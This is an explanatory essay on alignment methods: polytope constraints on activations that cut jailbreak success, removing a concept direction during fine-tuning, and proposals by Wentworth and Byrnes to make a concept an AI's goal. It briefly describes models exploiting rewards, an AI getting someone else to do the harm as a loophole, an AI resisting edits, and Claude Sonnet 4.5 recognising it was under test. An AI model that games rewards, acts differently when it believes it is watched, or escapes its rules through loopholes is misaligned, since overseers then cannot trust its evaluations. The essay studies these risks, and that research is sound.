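Instead of a direction to push along, researchers can define a region in which activations have to stay. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn such a region from examples labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". It is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides, and each side corresponds to one rule of the form

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

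where f is a vector of features computed from the activation, φₖ is a direction and ξₖ is a threshold. A small additional network computes the features, with a penalty that keeps most of them at or near zero. A text is safe if it satisfies all the rules.

When an activation breaks a rule, the method looks for the smallest change that brings it back inside the polytope, and the model continues from the changed activation. Activations already inside are left alone. The learned constraint is applied while the model runs and doesn't change its weights.

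The researchers trained each model's polytope on the three most effective attacks and then tested it against nine. The table shows the average attack success rate and the models' accuracy on a broad set of exam questions.

| Model | Attacks succeed: before | Attacks succeed: after | Exam accuracy: before | Exam accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 63.4% | 63.3% |

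In the smaller Qwen2 1.5B, attacks still succeeded 11.8% of the time, down from 27.6%. Under many attacks, the method also made Ministral produce incoherent text, which stops an attack but isn't a useful answer.

An ordinary neural network classified Llama 2's activations more accurately than the polytope did (97% against 91%), but gave worse protection when used for the same kind of steering.

The boundaries captured topics. Chen and colleagues masked words in texts about child abuse and found that one side of the polytope responded to kidnapping, another mainly to sexual content and a third to bullying. In a follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), the learned boundaries converged on only two planes, so separating these categories may not require much structure.

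A polytope's shape allows it to represent a relation, since the threshold of 3.5 on the four bound parts would be a flat side. The labels are more of an obstacle. If nearly every text about someone being injured is labelled unsafe, training does not push the polytope to distinguish the texts in which the model is responsible. Training would need pairs such as "I harmed the user" and "the user harmed me" with different labels.

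A correct boundary could also lead to a bad correction. Suppose the four parts all have strength 1 and the rule is

(assistant as installer) + (engineer as the one affected) + (loss) + (update as cause) ≤ 3.5

Lowering any one of the four by 0.5 satisfies the rule. We want the correction to change what the assistant does, but the rule is equally satisfied if the model represents the engineer's part less strongly. The model might then install the update anyway, with only a weaker representation of the fact that a person will suffer for it. A constraint on conduct therefore has to specify which part may change.

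### Fine-tuning with a concept removed

A constraint can also apply during training. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on its customer service records, in which staff are quick and well informed but sometimes insult customers. If researchers have found a direction v of length one for insults, they can remove it from every activation at a chosen layer while training runs:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

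Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training text more likely. While v is being removed, changing its strength before the point of removal has no effect on the output, so increasing it can't make the training text more likely. After training, the researchers stop removing v and hope that the model has learned the useful parts of the job without the insults. This isn't guaranteed, because the model could learn to insult customers through another direction or in a later layer.

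Removing one direction may be enough for a topic, but it would do a lot of damage for a relation made of bound parts. Let v point equally along the same four parts, so v = (½, ½, ½, ½). The table compares removing v with two other edits, on the forbidden text and on a permitted text that lacks the fourth part.

| Edit | Forbidden text (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes | Permitted text (1, 1, 1, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|
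| Subtract v | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Remove v | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75) |
| Lower the first part by 0.5 if the total exceeds 3.5 | (0.5, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |

Only the third edit leaves the permitted text unaffected. Removing v for a whole training run would distort almost everything the model learned about assistants, engineers, losses and causes. Concept removal works for a relation only if the model has a direction that is active only for the whole combination.

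Removing plain "harm" would make such a direction unnecessary, but the model would be less able to learn from examples in which somebody prevents harm or warns about it.

### Making a concept the goal

The methods so far limit what a model does without changing its goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes changing the goal. He assumes that an AI will develop many of the concepts that people use, which he calls natural abstractions. He also assumes that training will produce a general-purpose search process inside the AI, which can take any goal and look for ways to achieve it.

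With good enough interpretability tools, researchers would find the concept they want the AI to pursue, such as the user's intention, find the AI's search process, and make that concept the search's target. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. It would solve inner alignment, the problem of making sure the system pursues the intended goal, but researchers would still have to choose a goal that is safe to pursue, which is called outer alignment.

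In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Steven Byrnes makes a related proposal for hypothetical AI systems that learn roughly the way the brain does. These systems would have a world-model, which contains concepts, and a value function, which determines how attractive each thought is. The plan is to find the activity that represents "human flourishing" in the world-model and set its value very high. Byrnes compares the result to a person who has come to love the moon, and therefore collects moon-themed cards and would be horrified by a plan to blow it up. He claims only that he has no strong reason to believe his alignment plan wouldn't lead to a good future.

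Both proposals depend on the target concept being available in a usable form, and there are three ways in which it might not be.

**The AI may lack the concept.** In Byrnes's plan, the AI has to understand human flourishing before anyone can edit the value it assigns to that concept, but it must not yet be able to resist the edit. Byrnes hopes there will be a period when both are true. One commenter on the plan responds to worries about whether an AI would learn the concept. The commenter says an AI could pick up such abstract ideas fairly easily from text alone.

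This reply is less convincing for "harm caused by me". Byrnes calls this difficulty the *first-person problem* and gives the example "I am being corrigible and helpful" (corrigible means willing to accept correction). Researchers can find an AI's concept of human flourishing by showing it videos of people flourishing or talking about flourishing. To find its concept of being sincerely helpful itself, they would have to catch it being sincerely helpful, and its actions alone don't show whether it is sincere. Likewise, stories about harmful assistants may show how a model represents a character's actions but not how it represents its own.

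**The concept may not be bound.** Wentworth expects that specifying the goal will probably be less like picking out one concept and more like "writing our intended target in the AI's internal concept-language". For a relational goal, researchers would need to know that language's grammar as well as its vocabulary, including how it marks agents, patients and causes. The search process would also have to use those marks.

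Byrnes's plan is stricter, because the target must be a single unit in the world-model. He rejects one commenter's more precise goal, about the total well-being of all sentient beings, partly because it is a complicated thought with several steps. In his simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. If the weights depend only on which concepts are present, "I harm a human" and "a human harms me" get the same value.

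He does have an answer for one kind of relation. He suggests that the brain handles the thought of someone blowing up the moon as two steps, in which the moon is first there and then gone. In his account, the loss makes the thought unattractive even though it contains the moon, which has a high value. The same mechanism could make an AI dislike any thought in which a person stops flourishing, but it wouldn't treat harm by the AI differently from harm by someone else. That may be acceptable if the goal is to increase human flourishing, but not if the goal is a rule against causing harm.

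**The concept may fail when a system optimises for it.** A concept that works for familiar cases can fail in unfamiliar ones, and a system searching for the best plan will consider many unfamiliar cases. If an AI's goal were to keep "harm to a human caused by me" inactive, it could try having someone else do the harm. Whether this is a loophole depends on whether the AI's concept of causing includes indirect causes, and perhaps nobody has tested this.

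Byrnes accepts that an AI's concept of human flourishing could split apart as it learns, and that the plan gives people no control over what the AI would then care about. He is less worried that the AI would deliberately deceive itself, because it would judge any plan to do so by its current values. An AI that valued the moon, for example, would reject a plan to make itself mistake a paper circle for the moon. A commenter objects that people fool themselves in this way all the time, because they can only value what they can perceive. Wentworth doubts that retargeting would be robust enough for a superintelligent system, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

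Some objections concern the search process rather than the concept. One commenter on Wentworth's post points out that chess programs owe much of their strength to shortcuts that are useful only for winning. A program told to keep as many pawns as possible would have to learn new ones. Wentworth largely accepts this, but replies that systems specialised in this way wouldn't have the general intelligence that makes AI most dangerous. A different commenter doubts that a search process could be separated from shortcuts made for one goal. Wentworth answers that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a point is a useful guide whichever point you are trying to reach. People can also take on almost any task, from finding housing for 13 guests to moderating a debate, which suggests that a general search process is possible.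 Another commenter thinks that being able to read the target would help even if nobody can change it, because developers could restart training when they saw a bad one.

In a later update, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes warns against relying on interpretability alone. Some of what an AI learns may be impossible to describe, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. There may also be millions of concepts to check, and they will keep changing as the system learns. A company that keeps pausing its AI to inspect it could lose to one that doesn't. He still supports using interpretability as part of a plan.

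### Training without finding the concept

Developers usually train a model's behavior without trying to locate any concept inside it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *Constitutional AI*, an AI gives the feedback by following written principles. Neither method requires anyone to know whether a model represents harm as a direction, a tag or a product of vectors.

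Written rules have a major advantage for expressing relations. Grammar gives the rule "do not harm people" an agent and a patient, and the model can use everything it has learned about language to interpret the rule. Researchers can also add examples of reversed roles or indirect causes without first working out how the model will encode them.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* notes a disadvantage of both methods: they change weights throughout the model and reveal little about what it has learned about safety. Chen and colleagues add that models can learn to exploit the reward instead of becoming safer. A model that has learned not to harm people and one that has learned to avoid words associated with harm could score equally well on a test that doesn't distinguish them. The contrast set can help tell them apart.

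Testing a model by its answers alone can't rule out that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations, but had recognised that it was being tested. Its answers couldn't show whether it would avoid the same harmful actions when it believed the situation was real.
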